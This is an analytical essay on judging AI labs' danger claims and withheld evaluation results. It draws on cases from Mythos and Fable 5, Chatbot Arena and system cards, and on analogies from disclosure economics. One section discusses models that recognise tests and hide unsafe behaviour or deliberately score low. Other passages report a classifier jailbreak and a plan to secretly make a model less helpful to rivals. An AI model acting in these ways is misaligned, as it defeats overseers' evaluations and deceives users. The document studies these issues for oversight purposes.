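Zvi gave the best reason to believe Anthropic: a false claim would have been exposed quickly. Anthropic had given the model to the world's largest technology and security companies, and any of them could have reported that it was ordinary. A weak lab would have avoided that risk. The objection that the claim was marketing is a good reason to ignore the announcement and look at the tests, but it does little to help outsiders decide whether the claim is true, because a lab with a truly dangerous model has just as much to gain from publicity.

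### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Two months after the announcement, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, brought the public evidence together. It separated two skills that the debate had often confused: finding a vulnerability, or weakness, in a program, and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the weakness to crash the program or take control of it.

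The evidence on exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, some people had found the models equal because several early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview from before the April release, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

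It was harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is one of the few hard cases. Other AI tools had already scanned its code, which is among the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised a few false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that older AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. It might also mean that curl had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have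 found little. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers.

Partners' opinions don't all deserve the same weight. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said the model was better than its predecessors, but Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. The curl maintainer's unflattering report makes the favourable ones a little more credible, because it shows that people with access were free to criticise the model.

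Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, whereas attackers have to exploit them. The evidence was strongest for exploitation, so it supports Anthropic's claim of danger better than the claim that partners needed this particular model. Attackers don't need to discover new flaws if they can quickly exploit known ones that users haven't patched. Epoch AI expected that wide access to Mythos-level skills would force people to patch software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

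### What the release of Fable 5 shows

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Marcus took the launch as proof that the original warning had been hype. He wrote that the world had not ended and that a model that was too dangerous in April was suddenly for sale.

The absence of a disaster between April and June is poor evidence against the claim of danger, because only selected partners had access then. The release is more informative, but Anthropic had not concluded that such a model was harmless without safeguards. AWS (2026) described the restricted Claude Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers that screen for risky requests. Anthropic had also announced in April that it was developing safeguards for the general release of later models.

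The underlying model had, if anything, become more capable. On one test of complete cyberattacks listed by Epoch AI, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers when Fable 5 redirects a risky request. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on the classifiers. A jailbreak showed that they could fail and led the US government to intervene within days, though Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the failure mattered.

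If Anthropic had invented the danger, it would have had less reason to add safeguards that annoyed paying customers or to keep the unrestricted version from most of them. But the quick release counts somewhat against the original claim. Suppose a lab with a dangerous model has a 40% chance of selling a safeguarded version within two months, and a lab that exaggerated has a 70% chance. The likelihood ratio is 4/7, which would lower the probability of danger from 82% to about 72%. These figures are guesses, but the drop would be modest unless labs with dangerous models very rarely release safeguarded versions so soon.

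Commercial pressure can explain the timing without any dishonesty. Stratechery argued that frontier labs have to reach users directly, because cheaper competitors soon copy their models and because real-world use provides data for improving them. Anthropic introduced a rule with Fable 5 to keep all customers' data for 30 days. It said it needed the data to catch jailbreaks and would not train on it, but Stratechery doubted this restraint would last.

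One of Fable 5's safeguards had an even clearer commercial benefit. Anthropic planned to make the model secretly less helpful to people building competing frontier models. It argued that speeding up other developers could be dangerous and estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it agreed to tell users when this happened and send their requests to Opus 4.8. Stratechery described Anthropic's leaders as sincere about safety but called it troubling that their safety decisions so often helped the business. A lab's sincerity doesn't help outsiders check whether the lab is right.

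### GPT-2 and the cost of false alarms

Marcus traced the pattern to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. Several people who worked on that announcement, including Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a research paper, samples of the model's writing and a much smaller version of the model. The samples showed that GPT-2 could write unusually fluent text, but nobody could test in advance whether such text would do much harm to society.

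OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. In August 2019, two Brown University researchers published a model the same size as the full GPT-2, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Zvi called GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thought the concern had been reasonable at the time, because OpenAI did not know what the model could do.

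The claim that Mythos Preview was dangerous had better evidence behind it than the claim about GPT-2. The feared harm was specific, and a government body could test for it directly. Fort's small models reproduced parts of Mythos Preview's analysis, whereas the Brown researchers had built and published a model comparable to GPT-2. Anthropic also gave up much more revenue by withholding its model. OpenAI had no language model on sale in 2019, so it lost almost no revenue by keeping GPT-2 back, but Anthropic had many paying customers in 2026 who would have bought access to Mythos Preview.

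A record of false alarms should make outsiders more doubtful of the next warning, but only up to a point. Suppose half of all labs are careful and half are promotional. Both kinds issue warnings for 90% of their dangerous models. Careful labs also issue them for 10% of their harmless models, and promotional labs for 60%. Outsiders can't tell the two kinds of lab apart, and they initially put the chance that a given model is dangerous at 22%. The table shows what they should believe after a warning alone, and after a warning followed by a pass on the outside test described earlier.

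| Earlier false alarms by the lab | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance after a warning and a passed test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 92% |
| One | 32% | 88% |
| Two | 30% | 87% |

The first false alarm causes most of the loss in a lab's credibility, because it makes the lab look promotional. A warning always carries some information in this example, since even promotional labs warn more often about dangerous models than about harmless ones. A lab that has lost its reputation can recover nearly all of its credibility by passing an outside test.

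Outsiders should also be slow to call a warning false. A lab that withholds every model with a 10% chance of causing serious harm is right to do so, even though nine out of ten of those models would have been harmless. If partners fix enough software before a release, the attacks the lab warned about may never come, but outsiders would also see no attacks if the lab had made up the danger.

It is less clear whether GPT-2 should count against Anthropic. Patell and Guest note that a reputation for restraint makes later promises more credible, but that intentions change when the people in charge do. Some of the same people were involved in 2019 and 2026, which is a reason to carry over some of the doubt. But in 2026 they were working for a different company, with different evidence and far more revenue at stake.

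## Withheld test results

A lab can sell a model to the public and still withhold its test results. Customers can test how well the model writes code, but they can't repeat the most important safety tests. Labs often run those tests on a version without safeguards, which they don't sell, and some of the tests need specialists in fields such as virology.

A result can be missing for four main reasons. The lab may never have run the test. It may have run it and got a bad result, such as a low benchmark score or a high rate of lying. The test may have shown a dangerous capability. Or publishing the result might help attackers or rivals, even if it doesn't reflect badly on the lab.

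| Reason | Facts that point to it |
|---|---|
| The lab didn't run the test | A hurried release; outside testers who had no access; a later report that still lacks the result |
| The result was bad | The lab published the same test for earlier models; outsiders who repeat it get a poor score |
| The model has a dangerous capability | New filters on one subject; some functions open only to trusted users; briefings to government |
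| Publishing would help attackers or rivals | The lab confirms that the result exists, lets qualified outsiders see it and says when it will publish |

None of these facts is conclusive, but they can change the odds substantially. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models with missing biology test results had dangerous scores. Labs then add new biology filters to 80% of the dangerous models and, as a precaution, to 10% of the others. Eight dangerous models and nine others now have new filters, so an outsider who notices the filters on a model should raise their estimate of the chance that it had a dangerous score from 10% to 47%.

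### The best of several scores

Hiding some results can also make the published ones misleading. Picking one pass out of ten tests weakened the evidence in the earlier hacking example, and picking the best of several scores inflates a benchmark result. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, but chance makes each test equally likely to give 1,180, 1,200 or 1,220. The lab publishes only the best score.

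| Tests taken | Average published score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,209 |
| 3 | 1,213 |
| 10 | just under 1,220 |

With three tests, there are 27 equally likely sets of results. The best score is 1,220 in 19 of them, 1,200 in 7 and 1,180 in 1, which gives the average of 1,213. If a rival's model has a true score of 1,210, with the same random variation, and is tested once, the weaker model's best score from three tests will rank above it 56% of the time.

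Outsiders could correct the published scores if they knew how many tests each lab ran. If they know only that half of all labs test once and half publish the best of three, they should subtract about 7 points from every score. The labs that tested once then look 7 points worse than they are, and the others still look 7 points better. A lab that ran only one test can't easily prove it, for the same reason that Dye's manager can't prove he has learned nothing, so someone outside the lab has to count the tests.

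### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of their contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested several unreleased variants of a model at once and published a score only for the one they chose. By their count, Google tested 10 private variants between January and March 2025, and Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, tested 27. Including the Arena's separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic labs.

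Singh and colleagues estimated the advantage by simulating a company that keeps the best of 20 variants, and found a gain of about 50 points. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants, so the estimate is shaky. In a real experiment, they entered the same model twice without telling the Arena, and the two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

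LMArena, the organisation that ran the leaderboard, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this would fade as new votes came in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between variants. If a company tests 20 models and releases the best, its customers get a better model, and part of a benchmark's purpose is to help find it. LMArena also said that any provider could test privately, under a policy it had published in March 2024.

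LMArena made the stronger argument about the size of the effect, since a lucky score won't last through thousands of new votes. Its answer to the experiment was weaker. It pointed out that the identical models' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap could be chance. But a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that chance, at least until more people vote. Neither side was neutral. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena depended on the big labs to supply models.

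The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first reply missed the most interesting point, the scores that nobody publishes. If a company needs dozens of attempts to produce one good model, the failures are useful evidence of how well it builds models. Private tests also give companies examples of what voters ask. When Singh and colleagues trained a model largely on Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to real voters.

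Meta entered a customised version of Llama 4 on LMArena, so people were voting on the wrong model, and more votes could not have corrected the score. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's leaderboard policy as of April 30, 2026, still allows companies to test several variants privately. If a company releases one of them, Arena marks that variant's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test. These rules deal with most of the inflation, but outsiders still don't see the scores of abandoned variants. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each company to about three private variants at a time.

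### Late and missing system cards

Leaderboards measure how much people like a model's answers, so outsiders rely mainly on system cards for evidence about danger. In 2025, three leading labs released models without system cards.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on March 25, 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no safety report. According to a timeline compiled by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini explained on April 3 that the company considered the release "experimental". Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June. It told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", which might leave specialised versions without their own results.

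In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise made at an international summit in 2024, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. They complained that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies had tested the model. Google replied that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested it. Even if that is right, the reply didn't establish that the tests came before the release. The "experimental" label was a poor excuse for withholding test results, since anyone could use the model. Google had also published the benchmark results that would attract customers.

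OpenAI gave a different reason for not planning a safety report on GPT-4.1, which it launched on April 14, 2025, with results showing gains in programming. A spokesperson said that it was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by AllSides (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI was therefore citing GPT-4.1's relative weakness, and outsiders could check that claim by using the models. But benchmark scores don't measure how good a model's safeguards are.

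Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, was a harder case to interpret. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI didn't respond when asked whether a system card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, and outsiders had only his word that the tests had happened. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for more safeguards.

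xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, contained one bad result and one potentially dangerous one. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, Grok 4 was dishonest 43% of the time. On a test of practical virology, its two versions scored 60% and 71%, while human experts scored 22.1%. xAI said that it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons, and it judged the overall risk to be low. It also pointed out that such tests measure knowledge, which doesn't necessarily translate into greater risk.

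These results don't prove that xAI was hiding them in July. The card covers the versions on sale in August, after xAI had changed the model's instructions, and xAI gave no dates for its tests, so it may have run some of them after the launch. xAI was also willing to publish worse numbers. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a forum post, it soon released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, well above the 50% limit in its own safety rules. It argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that few people would use it as a general assistant. A lab that expects little harm from publishing a bad result has less reason to hide one, so if its results are missing, it more likely didn't run the tests or hadn't finished the report.

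### How much labs publish now

*Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) reports that by September 2026 most new frontier models came with some mixture of benchmark results and safety reports. xAI's card for Grok 4.5 reports results on biology, hacking, jailbreaks and other areas, and xAI tested the final version it released unless it states otherwise. But results are still hard to compare across labs. Campsie and colleagues found that labs often run different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings. A lab that picks the most flattering settings benefits in the same way as one that publishes its best score.

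A lab can also disclose one danger while saying nothing about another. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Two weeks later, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had filed a complaint. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer direct or stop a model. OpenAI's willingness to publish an alarming cybersecurity result makes embarrassment a less likely reason for not publishing the loss-of-control assessment, but it is not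 evidence of what that assessment would show.

Chinese labs publish much less. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, summarises a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The review found published safety results for 31 models, and for only 9 by the day of launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813, though the companies may have tested those models privately. When nearly every model is released without results, their absence is almost no evidence about any one model, but it is much stronger evidence when a lab normally publishes.

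The broadest measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the index's third edition in December, with the average score down from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta, which published no technical report for Llama 4, dropped from 60 to 31, and the French lab Mistral from 55 to 18.

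The average fell partly because the index changed. The 2025 edition used new criteria and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The index also covers much more than safety tests. For example, ten of the 13 companies lost points for disclosing none of the key information about environmental impact, which does not indicate that a model is dangerous. One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) states that the scores were already final by then.

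The spread of scores matters more than the average for interpreting a lab's silence. The researchers concluded that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities and much less on industry-wide incentives. If so, outsiders learn more by comparing a lab's disclosures with its own past ones than with its rivals'. Some labs may also be telling governments things they don't tell the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which covers 13 organisations, warns that companies increasingly share information in private.

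### When publishing a result is dangerous

Labs have a serious argument for keeping some results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network can serve as instructions for doing it again. Criminals can use even a bare score to identify which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking. Rivals can also learn from the score that a capability is within reach, and so invest in it with less fear of failure.

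The safety argument for withholding test results depends on how much detail they would reveal, because the danger to the public usually comes from the methods. OpenAI could announce that Astra had crossed its cybersecurity threshold without explaining any attack, and xAI could publish virology scores without giving instructions for working with viruses. A lab that cites public danger as a reason to withhold a score should therefore have to explain how the score alone would do harm. Otherwise, a lab could use the same excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

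Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding how to handle hazardous findings. Such a system would need independent people to check what the public can't see, and independent checks are rare even for published work. In a pilot sample of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny, and only one person assessed it.

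Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, shows both sides of the problem. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them at little risk.

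Outsiders could check the HAWK attack more easily than the AES one. As the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers secret keys. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed. A computer-checked proof can help confirm such a result, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

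### The cryptography statement of December 2026

In a joint statement posted on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

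The public had already spent several days guessing. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reported that the agency's notice described the discoveries as a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that even security experts had struggled to judge how serious the danger was. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

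Both companies urged a move to the post-quantum standards, which they said use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. This suggests that the flaws are in the older methods those standards would replace, such as ones based on factoring large numbers or on elliptic curves. But the companies didn't name an algorithm, and The Rupture Brief noted that they hadn't said whether the elliptic-curve mathematics behind bitcoin was safe. Even a careful warning narrows an attacker's search, because it has to give people some idea of where the threat is so they can prepare.

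The statement is also evidence that the unreleased models are strong, though it doesn't show how much of the work people did. It is much weaker evidence of how soon anyone could use the weaknesses. "Not an immediate threat" could describe an attack that would take a thousand years of computing or one that needs another six months of research. The companies also withheld the dates, so outsiders couldn't work out how long the companies had kept the findings to themselves.

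The companies had the usual reasons to look strong to investors and harmless to regulators, but they had more support for their claims than a lab that only announces a dangerous model. Each company said it had found weaknesses independently, and the government had acted on their reports. Both companies also moved up their own system upgrades from several years away to the first half of 2027. That costs money, although they would have had to upgrade eventually.

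The NSA has the expertise to check the findings, and its warning is better evidence than the companies' own word, but the public sees only the agency's conclusion. Independent cryptographers could examine the findings in confidence and publish a judgment on how severe they are. If the companies had a complete, practical attack, they could prove it by breaking a new key created by an outsider for the purpose. But that would reveal which cryptographic method was weak, and it wouldn't work for a theoretical attack too slow to run.

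The case for restricting the findings is that secrecy gives people time to upgrade. The companies argued that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy gives everyone longer to upgrade if adversaries are years behind, but if they are close behind, it adds little time and a prompt warning is worth more. The reason for secrecy should weaken as people replace the old methods, though it won't disappear at once, because attackers may have stored old encrypted messages to read later. If the companies still refuse to publish long after the upgrade, outsiders should grow more suspicious of the original claim.

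### When a model recognises a test

Even a full set of published results is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Navaie notes that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so a pass doesn't have its usual meaning. Suppose safe models pass a test of good behaviour 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time, so a pass is 4.75 times as likely from a safe model. If unsafe models recognise the test half the time and always behave well when they do, their pass rate rises to 60%, and a pass is only about 1.6 times as likely from a safe model.

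A failed test remains strong evidence that a model is unsafe. In the same example, an unsafe model was originally 16 times as likely to fail as a safe one, and it is still 8 times as likely when it can recognise half the tests. Similarly, in tests for dangerous capabilities, a model may get a low score by deliberately doing badly, but it can't fake a successful attack on a test network. When models can recognise tests, outsiders therefore lose a great deal of information if a lab hides an alarming result, but little if it withholds a reassuring one.

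## How investors and consumers read silence

Hiding a bad result works only if the audience doesn't assume the worst about what is missing. The streetcar companies of the 1890s took about two years to learn that silence was hurting them. Researchers can't ask those companies' investors how they interpreted each omission from the newspaper, but in an experiment they can ask the participants, and they also know what each silent player is hiding.

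### A game of show or hide

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, set up a simple game in which senders had private information and receivers had to act on whatever the senders revealed. Senders showed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were too trusting when a sender kept quiet. The researchers also asked both sides what they expected. Senders withheld information because they expected receivers to be too trusting. Their beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, and how much they hid depended closely on those beliefs.

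In a game like this, a receiver who is only a little suspicious of silence still guesses too high. Suppose a sender draws a whole number from 1 to 5 and wants the receiver to guess high. A receiver who ignores the reason for silence guesses the average, 3, while a warier one guesses 2.5. Senders with a 1 or a 2 still gain by hiding their number from the second receiver, so the average hidden number is 1.5 and the guess is one point too high.

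Jin and colleagues found that receivers trusted silence too much when they didn't get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to distrust it if they repeatedly find out what was withheld. Outsiders seldom get that feedback about AI labs, since a lab that abandons a model rarely publishes its scores afterwards. The failure isn't universal, since players in Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's card game usually disclosed everything when the incentives were simple.

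### Films that critics don't see

Film studios usually show new films to critics before they open, but occasionally withhold one. If audiences reasoned like Grossman's apple buyers, only the very worst film would gain from being withheld. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films and found that those withheld from critics earned 10% to 30% more in the United States than their quality and other features would predict.

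*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), a follow-up by the same researchers, estimates the premium at 20% to 30%. Once critics had seen the withheld films, they gave them an average score of 30 out of 100, and none reached 67. Fans were disappointed too, rating the films about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than films of comparable quality that critics had reviewed in advance. The premium was smaller in Mexico, where films typically opened later and American reviews were already available.

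These are correlations, and studios may withhold the films that have the most to gain from it. Horror films and thrillers, for example, were heavily over-represented among withheld films. When Brown and colleagues compared withheld films only with others that had a similar chance of being withheld, the premium rose to between 35% and 55%. Unusually expensive marketing went with lower revenue for withheld films, which counts against another explanation they considered, that some awful films had wonderful trailers. If that were so, studios should have profited from advertising those films heavily. Some other hidden difference could still explain part of the premium. The results also can't show how a good film would do if it were withheld from critics, because studios never withheld one.

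The premium's timing is harder to explain. From 2000 to 2005, studios withheld 43 of the 778 films analysed, and the premium was too small to distinguish from zero. From 2006 to 2009, they withheld 93 of 525, and the premium was large. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios at first overestimated audiences, then noticed that unreviewed films did fine and withheld more films, while audiences learned slowly.

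With experience, streetcar companies disclosed more and film studios disclosed less. One likely reason is that investors could spot missing information more easily than cinema-goers could. The *Chronicle*'s supplement printed companies' earnings together, so a missing company stood out, but many cinema-goers may not know that a film has no reviews. A benchmark missing from a lab's launch announcement is more like a missing film review, because readers may not notice it unless someone publishes a table with a blank in it.

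Brown and colleagues explain the premium by how many steps ahead people think, much as Bourveau and colleagues did for the streetcar companies. Suppose film quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A cinema-goer who reads nothing into missing reviews expects a quality of 50. One who thinks a step further realises that studios will exploit such people by withholding every film below 50 from critics, and so expects 25. A third, who believes the audience is an equal mix of the first two kinds, expects studios to withhold films below 37.5, and so expects about 19. If the real audience is split equally among the three groups, its average guess is about 31. Studios then gain by withholding any film worse than that, and the withheld films average about 16, half of what the audience expects.

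A trusting audience also makes silence weaker evidence of danger. In the earlier example, where the top tenth of models were too dangerous to release, 22% of silent labs had a dangerous model if outsiders reasoned correctly. If outsiders instead ignored the silence and assumed an average model (0.5), every lab with a below-average model would stay silent. The 100 labs with dangerous models would then make up 17% of the 600 silent labs.

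### Choosing among unknown AI systems

People may also misjudge how many products are bad. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 participants 30 decisions each: whether a skin blemish looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad, and participants were not told how many.

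Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label. The label was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones, like a model that does well on a benchmark and badly in real use. The table shows how often a system would be right if picked at random, and how often if picked from those with a high label.

| Bad systems among the ten | Picked at random | Picked by accuracy label |
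|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. With six bad systems, the label therefore made the AI systems worth using.

Participants who saw only names overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates barely improved, even though they learned after every decision whether it had been right. The label didn't change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. It added about 1.2 correct decisions in every ten when three systems were bad and 0.8 when six were, but made no clear difference when nine were. Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and saw enough information to identify the good one every time. They still let AI make only 57.7% of their decisions, perhaps because they trusted their own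 judgment too much or wanted to stay in control.

The researchers in this experiment decided what to reveal, so participants could learn nothing about a system from a missing label. The results are relevant to another premise of unraveling, that the audience knows how quality is distributed. In the earlier invented example, 30 of 100 models were weak, and a withheld model had a 47% chance of being weak. An outsider who believed that only 10 were weak, 10 were dangerous and 80 were ordinary would estimate that chance at 20%, even if they did the rest of the calculation correctly.

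### How often managers hide bad news

Investors have more money at stake than cinema-goers and more practice at interpreting announcements, yet managers still appear to withhold bad news from them. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, inferred this from share prices. If managers release good news as it arrives but save up bad news, prices should move less when good news is formally announced, because investors have already heard part of it. According to NYCU's *The Effect of News*, a review of the paper, the researchers measured price movements around dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts. As they had predicted, prices fell more on bad news than they rose on good news.

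The result also suggests that investors had not guessed all the bad news from the company's silence before the announcement. If they had, the share price would have fallen earlier and the announcement would have had little effect on it. But the size of a fall also depends on how bad the news is, and it may be that companies cut their dividends only when they are in serious trouble.

Companies also choose where to put bad news. George Mason University's *'Nothing to see here'* (2025) describes research finding that press releases contributed 27% of price discovery (the process by which new information reaches a share price) in companies' good years and 3% in bad ones. Min Shen, one of the researchers, said that companies delay bad news until they have to disclose it in filings. Shen's example of a distraction was a press release about a new AI model, rushed out before a disclosure of bad news.

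*How often do managers withhold information?* (Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, 2020) uses annual earnings forecasts and a more complex model related to Dye's to estimate how often silent managers are hiding something. By its estimate, an obstacle such as a lack of information prevented a forecast on about 35 of every 100 occasions. On the other 65, managers hid what they knew 17% of the time, or about 11 times. Managers were therefore silent on about 46 of every 100 occasions, and were hiding something on only about a quarter of those.

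In the simple version described earlier, that share would be about 41%. Real managers may hide less because silence makes investors more sceptical later. The researchers estimated that this scepticism reduced strategic withholding by a third. What managers did hide increased investors' uncertainty about earnings by only 3%.

Managers also volunteer plenty of bad news, as the 2026 paper on hidden disclosure costs by Bertomeu and colleagues shows. They compared each company's eventual earnings with analysts' expectations and checked whether its managers had issued a forecast. Their estimates imply the chances of a forecast shown below, where a standard deviation is a typical difference in earnings per share across the sample.

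| Eventual earnings compared with analysts' expectations | Chance that managers had issued a forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations worse | 27% |
| 1 standard deviation worse | 30% |
| As expected | 34% |
| 1 standard deviation better | 38% |
| 2 standard deviations better | 42% |

Managers with better news were only slightly more likely to forecast. Silence was about 1.3 times as likely from a company heading for terrible earnings as from one heading for excellent earnings, so it was weak evidence of bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues calculate that a silent company was worth 0.11 standard deviations less than analysts had expected. They derived that figure by assuming that investors reason correctly, not by measuring what investors actually concluded.

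An investor who assumed the worst about every silent company would undervalue some excellent ones. Aghamolla, Corona and Zheng (2019), in *No Reliance on Guidance*, report that both high-performing and troubled companies withhold earnings forecasts, while companies in the middle issue them. They explain this with a model in which forecasting is free and more capable managers forecast more accurately. Similarly, the strongest job applicants in Feltovich and colleagues' model didn't mention their grades.

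### Secrets with a respectable excuse

In the cases so far, the silent parties have given no reason for their silence. A company that sells shares to the American public must file its important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it may black out details that would help competitors. A lab is in a similar position when it admits that a test result exists but says that publishing it would do harm. In both cases, readers can see where information is missing, and the reason given may well be true.

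Until 2019, the SEC checked a company's reasons for redacting a document it filed. According to the law firm Troutman, the company had to apply for confidential treatment and give the SEC an unredacted copy. If the SEC refused, the company had to refile the document without the redactions.

Investors were still wary when companies redacted contracts. Share dealers sell at a slightly higher price than they buy, and part of that gap protects them against traders who know more than they do. *Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) found that this part of the gap grew when companies redacted contracts. Trading volume fell, and the market could absorb less buying and selling without the price moving. Companies were more likely to redact if they were in a competitive industry, which fits the official reason. They were also more likely to if they were losing money, which could mean they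 had something embarrassing to hide, or only that many loss-making companies are young and have valuable secrets.

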